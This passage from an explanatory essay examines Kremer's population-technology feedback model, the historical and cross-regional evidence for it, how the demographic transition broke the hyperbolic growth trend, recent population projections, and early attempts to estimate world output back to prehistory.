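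One could avoid this by supposing that φ was about 4 until recently and then fell below 1. Kremer admitted that the historical series could not rule this out, but he found it implausible because one discovery would have had to become less likely to lead to another while systematic science was replacing tinkering.

### Why population growth eventually slows

In the simple model, population adjusts instantly to any improvement in technology. That is a reasonable approximation when technology takes thousands of years to double, but it eventually fails because the growth rate of technology keeps rising and people can have only so many children. The full model lets population adjust at a limited speed.

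Kremer replaces the fixed income level with a curve, n(y), for population growth at each level of income. At very low incomes, deaths exceed births and the population shrinks, while at ȳ the population is constant. Above ȳ, population growth rises with income to a peak at y*, then declines as richer people have fewer children.

Income per person grows at the growth rate of technology minus (1−α) times the growth rate of population. With α = 2/3, population must therefore grow three times as fast as technology to keep income level. In the example where 100 million people improve technology by 0.1% a year, if population growth peaks at 2%, population can grow fast enough to offset the gains until it reaches 667 million, although income must rise slowly to bring about the faster population growth. At 800 million people, technology improves by 0.8% a year, and offsetting that would require population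 growth of 2.4%, which is above the peak. Income per person then rises by at least 0.13% a year, and at 1.6 billion people by at least 0.93%. Once income passes y*, births fall and income rises even faster.

Kremer could not solve the full model's two equations exactly, so he used a phase diagram, a chart on which each point is a combination of population and income per person, and arrows show how the two change from there. Population is on the horizontal axis and income per person is on the vertical axis. A horizontal line at ȳ marks the states in which population is constant. A second line marks the states in which income is constant, and it lies above the first wherever population is above zero.

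A world that starts to the left of the second line has few people and high incomes. Its population grows quickly, and technology improves too slowly to offset that growth, so income falls until the world crosses the line. A world that starts below ȳ loses people, which leaves more land for each survivor, so income rises above ȳ. Both worlds enter the region between the two lines, where population and income both rise, and stay there as long as population growth remains positive.

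In that region income must eventually pass y*. It cannot settle at a level where population is still growing, because steady population growth would produce technological progress fast enough to raise income again. This step requires φ to be no higher than 1 and B to be above zero. The condition on B also makes population growth hyperbolic in the simple model. Therefore, if births respond to income as Kremer assumed, any loop strong enough to make population growth hyperbolic will eventually make people rich enough for that growth to slow.

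Technological growth after that depends on φ. If φ = 1, it keeps rising for as long as population does. If φ is below 1, it may rise for a while because of earlier population growth, then settles at ψ × n / (1−φ). On Kremer's estimates, that is twice the rate of population growth, so technological growth would fade to zero if population stopped growing. If population growth turns negative at high incomes and stays negative, the population shrinks towards zero whatever φ is.

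Kremer noted that population in his simple equation would become infinite in finite time if births did not fall. The full model does not predict when this change happens, because it does not determine y* or the highest possible growth rate. Given a ceiling on growth, however, we can estimate how early the population must leave the hyperbola. With B = 1 and a ceiling of 2%, it leaves about 50 years before the singularity date. World population growth peaked at about 2% in the 1960s, about 60 years before the doomsday date of 2026.

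The comparison does not test the model, because Kremer published in 1993 and his data already included the slowdown in population growth after the 1960s. The rise in income follows from the rest of the model, but he assumed that births decline at high incomes. He had theoretical reasons for this assumption, such as parents giving up more income to spend time on children when wages are higher, as well as surveys of actual fertility.

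A forecaster could have drawn the falling part of the curve in 1960. Coale wrote that year that, until the 1930s, every area that became highly industrialised had gone through a long and almost unbroken decline in fertility, although the American baby boom had since complicated the pattern. Together with a model like Kremer's, that observation would have given the forecaster a reason to expect the doomsday curve to fail.

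Jones modeled the same history in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable* (2001), aiming to match thousands of years of nearly flat living standards followed by a dramatic rise in less than two centuries. He found that the circle of people and ideas was central, and so was an improvement in institutions that promote innovation, such as property rights. Kremer had treated differences in institutions as fluctuations in g that average out over very long periods, but a lasting improvement would not average out. In Kremer's simple model, the time remaining before the singularity date is (1−α) / (g × p), so a reform that doubled inventiveness per person would halve it. A forecaster who missed such a reform would get the date badly wrong, even after measuring every other part of the loop correctly.

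## The evidence for Kremer's feedback

Kremer tested his model in two ways. He checked whether the growth rate of world population had risen in proportion to population, as von Foerster and his co-authors had found, and he compared parts of the world that lost contact with one another at the end of the last ice age. The comparison is more direct evidence about the cause because it tests whether places with more people made more progress, which can't be determined from a curve fitted to the world total.

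### The regression on world population

Kremer collected 38 estimates of world population between one million BC and 1990, which gave him 37 periods. Most of the figures up to 1900 came from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. He worked out the average growth rate in each period and fitted a straight line relating it to the population at the start. If growth is proportional to population, the line slopes upwards from zero. If technology improves at a steady pace of its own, the line is flat and lies above zero. He found

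growth rate (% a year) = 0.524 × population (billions) − 0.002

Growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people, and the constant was indistinguishable from zero. The standard error (the likely size of chance error) was 0.026 for the slope and 0.036 for the constant. Differences in population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

The slope barely changed when Kremer dropped everything before 200 BC (0.537) or gave more weight to long periods, whose averages are less noisy (0.504). Alternative population series by Edward Deevey and Colin Clark gave 0.522 and 0.497, and one by John Durand, with only five periods, gave 0.816. When Kremer estimated the feedback exponent B from the data instead of fixing it at 1, he got values from about 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the weighting and the end date. He advised caution about these estimates because a wide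 range of values fitted almost equally well.

A line like this gives little information about the distant past, because growth was then so slow that the line can be off by a large factor and still miss by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. For 4000 BC, with 7 million people, it gives growth of less than 0.002% a year, while the atlas figures imply 0.069%. Grouping Kremer's figures into four long periods makes proportional errors easier to see. In his simple model, every value in the last column would be the same.

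| Period | Average population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–10,000 BC | 1 | 0.00035% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 20 | 0.037% | 1.8% |
| AD 1–1600 | 270 | 0.073% | 0.3% |
| 1600–1960 | 1,050 | 0.48% | 0.5% |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, population rose about a thousandfold and the growth rate nearly 1,400-fold, which is impressively close to proportional for such a crude model. The model fits the middle rows much less well. Population was thirteen times larger after AD 1 than in the ten thousand years before, but it grew only twice as fast.

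### Does the regression show more than a rising growth rate?

Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, argued that Kremer's regressions show only that the growth rate has risen, which nobody disputes. If population had grown slowly until 1700 and then at a faster constant rate, the fitted line would still slope upwards, because all the small populations come before the change and the large ones after it. In the discussion of the essay, Garfinkel reported estimating the exponent from population data up to 1700 at roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes plain exponential growth and excludes Kremer's value of 1.

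Kremer had also looked for the relationship in early data. He extended the sample one period at a time and found that population was a statistically significant predictor of growth by 4000 BC. The relationship lost significance when the Roman empire began to decline, and again around the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. With longer periods weighted more heavily, it was significant at every date after 4000 BC. His result is compatible with Garfinkel's because Kremer assumed an exponent of 1 and tested whether the slope was above zero, while Garfinkel estimated the exponent. Growth could have sped up somewhat before 1700 without being proportional to population.

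Roodman replied that Garfinkel's criticism was overstated. Any curve fits any history if the errors can take any form, so a proper test needs an assumption about how the errors behave. Kremer made such an assumption, and Garfinkel's counterexample ignored it. If the world had made one jump, a straight line would leave errors in runs, and Kremer checked for runs.

That is a good defence of the method, but the check suggested that successive errors were correlated. The Durbin–Watson statistic is about 2 when successive errors are uncorrelated and falls towards 0 as they become more positively correlated. It was 1.10 in Kremer's main regression and 0.84 in the version that gave more weight to long periods. Treating 200 BC to 1960 as a separate period raised it to 1.73. Kremer suggested that the settlement of new land and biological evolution might have added to growth before 200 BC, though he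 also thought the break might be due to chance.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, raises a different problem with the regression. In Kremer's model, a plague also slows later growth, so the damage compounds. But his statistical method gives each period a separate error, as if the shock ended with the period. As a result, his equation for one ten-year period contradicts his equation for two five-year periods. Roodman thinks the method probably understates how often extreme outcomes occur. Kremer's margins of error are therefore hard to accept as stated.

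A more practical weakness for forecasters is that the version of the regression that favours long periods will be slow to show that the feedback has stopped, because it gives a decade a tiny fraction of the weight of a prehistoric age. Population growth had stopped accelerating by the 1970s, but when Kremer used this version to test for a break in 1970, he found little evidence of one. He still believed that the slowdown was different in kind from earlier ones, because rising incomes, rather than war or disease, had caused it.

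### How good are the population figures?

Garfinkel also doubted the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to "a single speculative paragraph" in a much older book. The four series Kremer used give some idea of the uncertainty. For 4000 BC, the estimates are 7 million people (the atlas) and 86.5 million (Deevey). For the time of Christ, they are 133 million (Deevey), 170 million (the atlas), 256 million (Clark) and 300 million (Durand).

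The choice among these estimates determines whether growth appears to speed up or slow down after AD 1. With 170 million people in AD 1, average growth rises from 0.037% a year over the preceding ten thousand years to 0.061% over the next fifteen centuries. With 255 million, it falls from 0.042% to 0.034%. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defended continuous acceleration in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, accepted that an error of this size was plausible and could remove the acceleration across those centuries. He thought this made little difference to the overall case, since growth had clearly sped up over longer spans and after 1500.

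The most detailed criticism of the atlas is Guinnane (2021), *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*. Guinnane, an economic historian at Yale, examines how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their numbers, but does not discuss Kremer. McEvedy and Jones printed figures for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, although they wrote that they had nothing to base a calculation on. In 35% of the countries with an estimate, population exactly doubles between the years 1 and 1000. The atlas gives Afghanistan half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, because they knew nothing about Afghanistan and thought Iran was similar.

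Kremer argued that ordinary measurement error would work against his model, because an estimate that is too low by chance makes a small population appear to be followed by fast growth. He also thought that any smoothing by McEvedy and Jones would have favoured the rival hypothesis of steady exponential growth. Guinnane gives reasons to doubt both points. The errors are not random, because McEvedy and Jones rounded large populations more coarsely than small ones and copied growth rates from one country to its neighbours. Copied errors do not cancel when countries are summed into a world total.

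McEvedy and Jones also said they set the world total for AD 1 at 100 million below their total for AD 1000 because this fitted a rising curve better. A low figure for AD 1 makes growth look slower before that date and faster after it, so in this case the smoothing favored Kremer's hypothesis.

The other series also provide little independent confirmation. McEvedy and Jones drew on Clark and Durand, and acknowledged that their world totals agree with earlier ones largely by construction. Angus Maddison's widely used estimates rely heavily on McEvedy and Jones's atlas for everything before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

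Any plausible revision of the population estimates would still show some acceleration. At the average growth rate of the first sixteen centuries AD, a population would grow from one person to four million in about 21,000 years. By 10,000 BC, humans and their ancestors had existed for far longer than that but numbered only a few million, so growth in prehistory must have been much slower. The estimates are too poor to show whether growth sped up steadily or in a few jumps.

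### Regions cut off when the ice melted

At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded land bridges and ended almost all contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If these regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more people and, on Kremer's account, should have progressed faster. If technology improves regardless of population, a region's size should have made no difference to its progress.

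According to Kremer, when Columbus re-established contact, the technology of five regions ranked in order of their land area. The Old World came first. The Americas had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars. The hunter-gatherers of mainland Australia had boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools, and Tasmania lacked all three. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to land area, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island.

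Population density followed a similar order. The last column below gives the densities that Kremer's equation produces when it is made to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People c. 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Kremer's equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
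| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | – |

Tasmania may have been more densely populated than Australia, which would contradict the ranking. Kremer answered that more than half of Australia is desert, so Tasmania probably had fewer people for the quality of its land. Australia has over a hundred times the area of Tasmania and about the same density, while the Old World has eleven times the area of Australia and more than 150 times the density. The equation reproduces this unusual pattern because hyperbolic growth is barely visible for thousands of years and then becomes very fast.

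The equation predicts magnitudes poorly. It gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density. To match the Old World, the growth rate must rise by 3.35 percentage points per billion people, more than six times the regression's slope of 0.524. With the regression's slope, the Old World would have grown from 2.6 million people in 10,000 BC to about 3 million in 1500, instead of 407 million. With the larger slope, the Old World would have been growing by almost 1.4% a year in 1500, whereas the world as a whole grew by about 0.25% a year in the following century.

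Kremer offered several explanations for the gap, such as too low an estimate of the starting population and differences in the quality of land. If ten million people were alive in 10,000 BC and the whole world is treated as one region, the required figure falls to 0.85 percentage points per billion, much nearer the regression estimate. He also conceded that two assumptions of the simple model might be wrong, namely that technology spreads instantly within a region and that each person adds a constant percentage to it.

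The ranking is still better evidence than the regression for an effect of population on technology. Better technology produces larger populations, so the two would rise together even if population had no effect on technology, but technology did not determine the land area of each region. There are only five regions, however, and the large ones had other advantages. A bigger landmass is likely to have more wild plants and animals worth domesticating, so its people would take up farming earlier even if the number of inventors made no difference. The odds of 1 in 120 are evidence against chance, but not against explanations of this kind.

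### Do larger groups have better tools?

In 2004, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used Tasmania to illustrate a mathematical model of how small groups lose skills. In his model, people copy the most skilled person they know and usually do slightly worse, but occasionally someone gets lucky and does better. A large group produces enough of these improvements to make up for the poor copies, but a small group may not, in which case its skills decline. Henrich's model therefore covers the loss of old technology as well as the invention of new technology, while Kremer's simple model left out loss.

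Archaeologists disagree about whether Tasmania fits the proposed relationship between population size and technological complexity. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) cites a review of the archaeological record reporting that Tasmanians stopped making simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including canoes and clothes. Dwight Read's *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) rejected the relationship after analysing data from Tasmania, Arctic hunter-gatherers and fishing groups in Oceania.

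Yet the best-known result in favour also comes from Oceania. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd's *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010) compared the fishing gear of ten island groups around the time of early contact with Europeans, and found that small populations had simpler gear. Kline and Boyd measured complexity by counting working parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a baited bamboo crab trap scored 16. Two earlier studies had found no such effect, but they used groups living on continents, where nobody had measured contact with neighbours. Contact matters because the theory treats a small group that can copy from a large neighbour as part of a larger population.

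Counting a group's members but not its contact with other groups could hide a strong effect of population. In the model of such contact in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, the number of tools that a population can sustain rises with the square of its size, or with the fourth power for tools made by combining others. Under the square rule, one population of 2,000 keeps twice as many tools as two separate populations of 1,000 combined, even if the two have no tools in common.

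The link between population and technology also seems to depend on how people get their food. Collard and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 small farming and herding groups. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts. The risk of food running out, a rival explanation, accounted for no additional variation. Among North American hunter-gatherers, the same researchers found nearly the opposite. *Tool use as adaptation* summarises that result as evidence that groups in riskier environments have more elaborate tools. This is a problem for Kremer's argument, because everyone lived by hunting and gathering for the first 99% of the time his data cover.

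Studies that compare toolkits with population sizes also have trouble telling cause from effect. A group with better nets and traps can feed more people, so even a strong correlation might come from technology raising population, the other half of Kremer's loop. The studies also don't all measure the same thing. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026), a paper on explanations of human evolution, distinguishes the number of parts in a tool and the number of steps needed to make it from the variety of tools in a kit, and argues that variety is not complexity. Some of the conflict between earlier studies may come from confusing these measures.

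Experiments can settle which way the cause runs, but only for small groups over short periods. In the 2019 study, people made paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four members of the previous generation. People who saw more planes had access to better ones, as Kremer's model would lead one to expect. But flight distances improved over the generations only when people saw a single predecessor's work. The experimenters suspected that seeing several designs at once had overloaded people's memories. An earlier experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues found an advantage for larger groups, but *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that the result concerned keeping a technology rather than making it more complex.

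Making paper planes is a poor stand-in for metallurgy, and people with writing, or with months to compare designs, would be less likely to suffer from having too many designs. Still, the experiment shows that a larger group can have more good ideas available and fail to build on them, whereas Kremer's simple equation treats these two steps as one.

### Does better technology lead to more people?

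Kremer assumed this half of the loop in his tests. Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested it in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. If Malthus was right, places with better technology should have had more people per square kilometre but about the same income per person.

They needed a measure of technology that a large population could not have produced. They used the time since a region took up farming, and traced differences in that time to how many wild plants and animals suitable for domestication had lived there in prehistory. Technology measured this way had a clear positive effect on population density in all three years. Its effect on income was about a tenth as large and could not be distinguished from zero. Regions whose technology advanced most between 1000 BC and AD 1 also gained more people over the next thousand years,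 without becoming noticeably richer.

The population figures again come from McEvedy and Jones. Guinnane found that many of the countries in the study, including three-quarters of those in the Western Hemisphere, were not separate observations, because Ashraf and Galor had split up the atlas's regional totals. When he removed these countries, the effect he examined remained statistically significant but changed greatly in size. He also showed that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. If they gave farming regions more people because farming supports more people, some of the relationship between technology and density in the data comes from that assumption.

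Better records exist for a few countries. Ashraf and Galor cite studies in which higher incomes went with more births and fewer deaths in England from the Middle Ages to the eighteenth century, and in Sweden in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

### How well supported is each link?

The link from income to population has the firmest support, at least for Europe before industrialisation, because it rests on records of births and deaths. There is also little doubt that better technology raised output enough to feed more people, given how much farming raised population density. However, Garfinkel's reading of agricultural history suggested that Kremer's model overstates the role of innovation. Clearing new land and spreading existing crops can raise output without new inventions.

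The evidence that more people produce more technology is weaker. Evidence from the isolated regions and the farming societies supports the idea, but evidence from the hunter-gatherers mostly does not, and much depends on whether people can learn from outsiders. The claim that growth in technology rises in proportion to population has the least support. Kremer's figures for the sixteen centuries after AD 1 do not show it, and the experiments suggest that extra ideas can go unused.

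The date of the singularity depends on this part and on the strength of the whole loop. Starting from the 425 million people alive in 1500, Kremer's simple equation gives an infinite population in 1949 with the slope from his regression, and in about 1570 with the slope that matches the Old World.

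## How the demographic transition broke the feedback

The link from income to population had the firmest historical support of the four links in Kremer's loop, but it is the one that failed. In the twentieth century, people kept inventing things and their inventions kept raising output per person, but higher incomes stopped leading to more children. Demographers call this change the demographic transition. As a society develops, its death rate falls, its birth rate falls some decades later, and its population grows quickly in between.

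In the data Kremer used, world population grew by 1.8% a year in the 1950s, 2.0% in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s. Annual growth peaked at 2.3% in 1963, according to Our World in Data (2025). It is now about 0.8%. If growth had stayed at about half a percentage point for each billion people, as in Kremer's regression, it would now be above 4%.

### Why higher incomes led to fewer births

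Raising children takes time, and parents lose more income for each hour of it as wages rise. Suppose each child takes a fifth of a parent's working hours and needs goods worth 2 a year. A parent who could earn 10 gives up 4 for each child, and a parent who could earn 40 gives up 10. But that is only a quarter of the richer parent's potential income, compared with two-fifths of the poorer parent's, so the richer parent could afford more children. Higher wages reduce births only if parents would rather spend the extra income on something else. Kremer suggested a formula for parents' preferences that meets this condition, in which each further child adds less satisfaction than the one before, while each extra unit of other spending always adds at least a fixed amount.

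Oded Galor and David Weil, whose 1992 work Kremer cited, focused on women's wages. If a mother earns 5, a father earns 10 and a child takes a fifth of the mother's time, the child costs about 7% of what the couple could earn. If her wage rises to 10, the child costs 10%. Doubling both wages would have left the share unchanged, so children become more expensive relative to income when the gap between women's and men's wages narrows.

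In a later model, Galor and Weil explained the transition through education. Faster technological change makes schooling more valuable, so parents spend more on each child and have fewer of them. A family with 12 units to spend can raise six children at 2 units each, or two children at 6 units each, with 4 of the 6 spent on schooling. In this account, technology breaks the link from income to population but strengthens the link from people to ideas, since two educated children may well invent more than six uneducated ones.

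Lower child mortality explains part of the fall in births, but less of the fall in population growth. Parents who only replace the children they lose will have fewer births when more children survive, but raise the same number. Growth slows only if parents had been having extra children as a precaution. Suppose they want to be at least 95% sure that two will survive. When 60% of children survive, they need six births and raise 3.6 children on average. When 95% survive, they need three births and raise 2.85 on average, which is still enough for the population to grow.

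These explanations fit the recent decline less well. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who analysed fertility in 236 countries since 1950. They found that the recent fall was concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Those women give up the least income by having a child, so the cost of time should have affected them least. The economists concluded that none of the usual explanations accounts for this pattern, and they conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap. The blog's comment adds birth control, with a delayed effect, to the explanation.

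A forecaster can see that a link has failed without knowing why, but the reason affects whether the link might recover. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick argue that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back up to 2.1 children per woman, the level that keeps a rich country's population constant.

### The latest projections

The UN has been lowering its population projections. The 2019 edition had the population reaching 10.9 billion in 2100 and still growing, and the 2022 edition had it peaking at 10.4 billion in 2086 (Our World in Data, *Peak global population and other key findings*, 2024). The current edition, published in July 2024, has it peaking at just under 10.3 billion in 2084. *World Population Prospects 2024* (UN Population Division, 2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The next revision is expected in mid-2027 (Engelman, *Demographic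 and Contraceptive Research Technology and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics*, 2026).

Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect world population to peak much earlier, at about 9 billion around 2056. They put the global replacement level closer to 2.2 births per woman than 2.1, because more children die in poor countries, and they think fertility has probably already fallen below it. In 37 countries with recent data, births were 9.3% lower than the UN had projected.

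Much of the disagreement is about what happens after fertility has fallen very low. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) explains that the UN's model projects some recovery, partly because fertility has recovered in some countries. The Global Burden of Disease project instead ties fertility to its projected causes, and projects a steeper and longer decline. Population growth keeps slowing under both approaches, so the choice between them affects the projected date of the peak but not the conclusion that the hyperbolic extrapolation fails.

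### What a forecaster could have known in 1960

France's birth rate began to fall in the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before most of Europe's. Between 1800 and 1950 the French population grew by less than half, while that of England and Wales grew nearly fivefold. France was not richer than England when the fall began, so income cannot fully explain it. By the 1930s, though, births had been falling for decades in every highly industrialised area (Coale, 1960), while the curve for the world as a whole still fitted well.

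In 1960 the world had about 32 births a year per thousand people. With that birth rate and no deaths at all, the population would have grown by 3.2% a year, and von Foerster's formula required faster growth than that from about 1996. With 8 deaths per thousand, roughly today's rate according to Our World in Data, the population would have grown by 2.4% a year, and the formula required more than that from about 1986. After that, the population could stay on the curve only if the birth rate rose, but long-run evidence from rich countries suggested it would fall.

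Yet a forecaster who relied on births in rich countries would have raised the alarm too early. World population grew only 1.1% a year in the 1930s, and that rate nearly doubled by the 1960s. Most people lived in poor countries, where birth rates were still high and death rates were falling fast. The transition speeds up population growth before slowing it down, so the early stages of the failure looked like support for the hyperbola. To avoid this mistake, the forecaster would have had to follow both births and deaths, in poor countries as well as rich ones.

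The baby boom after the Second World War was a second false signal, in the opposite direction. American women had a little over two children each in the mid-1930s and about 3.7 in the late 1950s, while incomes rose strongly. Someone checking the link in the world's richest large country in 1957 could reasonably have concluded that it was working again. A longer record would have helped them avoid this mistake, because American women had averaged about seven children in 1800, when incomes were far lower. The boom was also too small to keep a population on the curve for long. At its height the United States had about 25 births per thousand people, which even with no deaths would allow growth of only 2.5% a year, a rate the formula reaches by 1987.

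Statistical tests of fit took much longer to detect the change, and they disagreed. Even with data up to 1990, Kremer's weighted regression barely showed a break at 1970, though the unweighted one did show it. The matter was hard to settle because growth in the 1980s was no further below his fitted line than growth in the 1950s had been above it. The line gives 1.3% a year for the 1950s and 2.3% for the 1980s, while actual growth was 1.8% in both decades. The error became much larger than any before it only in the 1990s, when the line gives 2.8% and the population grew by about 1.4% a year.

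| What the forecaster checks | When it shows trouble | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Births in rich countries | By the 1930s | Falling deaths in poor countries, then the baby boom |
| World birth rate against the growth the formula needs | 1960 | It gives only a latest date for the failure |
| World growth rate | The 1970s | Unusually fast growth in the 1950s and 1960s |
| Total population against the formula | About 1993 | The total had been running ahead of the formula |

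Checking the links in the feedback loop therefore gave an earlier warning than checking the curve's fit, by at least a decade if the forecaster used the birth-rate calculation. It was less useful for dating the change. In 1960 a careful forecaster could have said that the hyperbola would probably fail before the end of the century, but not that population growth would peak within three years. According to Our World in Data, demographers predicted the slowdown, which suggests that the evidence was usable at the time.

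### Did the economy stop accelerating for the same reason?

The essayist Scott Alexander extended the argument from population to the economy in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). For most of history, the world economy took less and less time to double, and the trend pointed to infinite output early in the twenty-first century. Around 1960, the doubling time stopped shrinking. Alexander argued that economic growth depends on people and technology, and that technology also depends on people, so the economy could not keep growing hyperbolically once population stopped doing so.

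Part of this is arithmetic. The growth rate of total output is the sum of the growth rates of population and income per person, so the fall in population growth from 2% a year to 0.8% takes 1.2 percentage points off output growth, whatever happens to ideas.

Slower population growth should have affected the supply of ideas later. Children born in 1963 could not have invented much before the 1980s, and the number of adults kept rising rapidly for decades after births slowed. Slower population growth therefore can't explain why income per person stopped accelerating as early as 1960. Alexander partly anticipated this problem, pointing out that most new technology comes from a few advanced countries, where population growth slowed earlier, and that ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Those additions make the story more believable, but they also mean that world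 population was the wrong curve to watch for the economy's turning point.

His chart also exaggerates the turn somewhat. It shows years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which stretches out the most recent decades. Counting back from 2100 instead brings the last points much closer to a straight line. The slowdown still appears when growth is plotted against the size of the economy, which doesn't require choosing a reference year.

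### A new curve for the same population

The physicist Victor Yakovenko responded to the slowdown by looking for a better curve. He fitted population data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and concluded that growth was hyperbolic only from about 1700 to 2000. Before that he found several thousand years of exponential growth, then a long period of gentle acceleration. The gentle curve, which fits the data up to 1700, has a singularity in 3130, while the curve for 1700 to 2000 has one in 2030. Von Foerster and his co-authors had said that forecasters in earlier centuries could have come close to their date, but on Yakovenko's fit a forecaster in 1700 would have missed it by more than a thousand years.

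To keep the population finite after 2000, Yakovenko borrowed a technique from quantum physics. His formula is approximately

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

where C is 263 billion. When 2030 is far off, the 32 hardly matters and the curve is the ordinary hyperbola. Near 2030 the 32 stops the bottom of the fraction from reaching zero, so the population peaks at 8.23 billion and then declines, retracing its rise in reverse. It would be back to 5.82 billion by 2062.

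The population has already passed that peak. StatisticsTimes' *World population* gives 8.30 billion for July 2026, based on UN projections. Yakovenko used World Bank data, which are slightly lower, at 8.06 billion for 2023, but adding about 69 million people a year since then still gives nearly 8.27 billion. His curve gives about 8.16 billion for 2026, which is less than 2% too low, but its growth rate of 0.4% a year is only half the actual rate. The 1960 formula's error was also much larger for growth than for the total.

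Births and deaths make a population peak in 2030 very unlikely. About 132 million people are born each year and 63 million die, so births would have to halve or deaths double within four years. Engelman adds that a population keeps growing for a while after fertility falls to replacement level, because the large generations born earlier are still having children. Yakovenko allowed that the decline might come a decade or two after 2030 and thought this would not alter his main findings. That is fair on a scale of ten thousand years, but the date was the main thing his curve offered as a forecast.

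The peak comes from how Yakovenko chose to remove the singularity. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had applied a similar correction to the number of people added each year instead of to the population. His curve also begins as a hyperbola, but it levels off and never declines. Yakovenko rejected it because it puts the peak in the yearly increase at the singularity date of 2030, and the actual increase had peaked decades earlier. That counts against Kapitza's version but doesn't establish Yakovenko's, since many other curves could follow the same hyperbola and then bend.

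Yakovenko attributed the hyperbolic period to fossil fuels, because atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. He also suggested that growth had to slow once its timescale approached a human lifetime. But his forecast does not use any measurement of births, and the 32 years come from the fit.

The apparent date of the break also depends on what one plots. Yakovenko plotted one divided by the population and saw the data leave the straight line after 2000. In *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025) examined the growth rate and found that the 1960 equation described about 290 years well, but that a different pattern had held for the last six decades. That puts the change in the 1960s, more than thirty years earlier than in Yakovenko's plot, although both cover much the same population history.

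### What remains when the loop is broken

When higher incomes no longer lead to more people, people still produce ideas and technology keeps improving, but population growth then determines how fast it improves. This follows from Jones's idea production function whenever φ is below 1.

If the number of researchers stops growing, technology keeps improving, but more slowly. Suppose technology is improving by 1% a year when the number levels off, and Kremer's estimates hold, with φ at 2/5 and ψ at 6/5. The rate then falls to about 0.6% after a century and 0.14% after a thousand years. By then technology would be about 26 times its present level, and it would continue to grow without limit.

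Jones later studied what happens if the population shrinks, and found that knowledge and living standards then stagnate. Each generation of researchers is smaller than the last, so all the research that people will ever do adds up to a finite amount. If the number of researchers falls at a steady rate d and technology is now growing at rate a, technology eventually reaches

(1 + (1−φ) × a / (ψ × d))^(1/(1−φ))

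times its present level. With a at 1% a year and the same exponents, a decline of 1% a year means that technology never quite doubles. A decline of 0.5% a year, roughly what a fertility rate of 1.8 would eventually produce, allows it to triple. The result does not depend on ideas becoming harder to find. With both exponents equal to 1, as in Kremer's simple model, a decline of 1% a year limits technology to 2.7 times its present level.

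The number of researchers can rise for a long time while the population falls, because only a small share of people do research and many countries are only beginning to contribute. That could postpone stagnation by generations, but not indefinitely, since the share cannot exceed 100%. Jones's result also assumes that the decline never ends. The UN's central projection has the population falling by only about 100 million between its peak and 2100, but *Human Extinction* (2025) points out that if fertility then stayed at its projected 2100 level, the population would eventually fall to zero. Stagnation would come long before that, unless fertility recovered or something other than people took over the research.

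## Curves fitted to the history of world output

Population growth slowed after the 1960s, but the world economy kept growing faster than in any period before 1950. Some forecasters therefore looked for acceleration in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Roodman preferred output to population because he thought it was a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate.

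### Estimating output back to prehistory

The economist Brad De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person. He took the population figures from Kremer and remarked that using another authority's figures would have made little difference, since the authorities mostly agree. He added that their agreement doesn't mean they are right.

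For income since 1820, De Long used Angus Maddison's work. He had almost no data for earlier dates, so he inferred income from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. Like Malthus, De Long assumed that population had always grown faster when people had more to live on, and he applied the same relationship to the previous million years.

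Before 1820, then, output is the product of population and an income per person that is itself estimated from population. De Long's rule assigns people in a population growing by 0.1% a year about a third more income than people in a constant one. Faster population growth therefore raises estimated output, which builds into the data some of the relationship between growth and size that forecasters hope to discover there.

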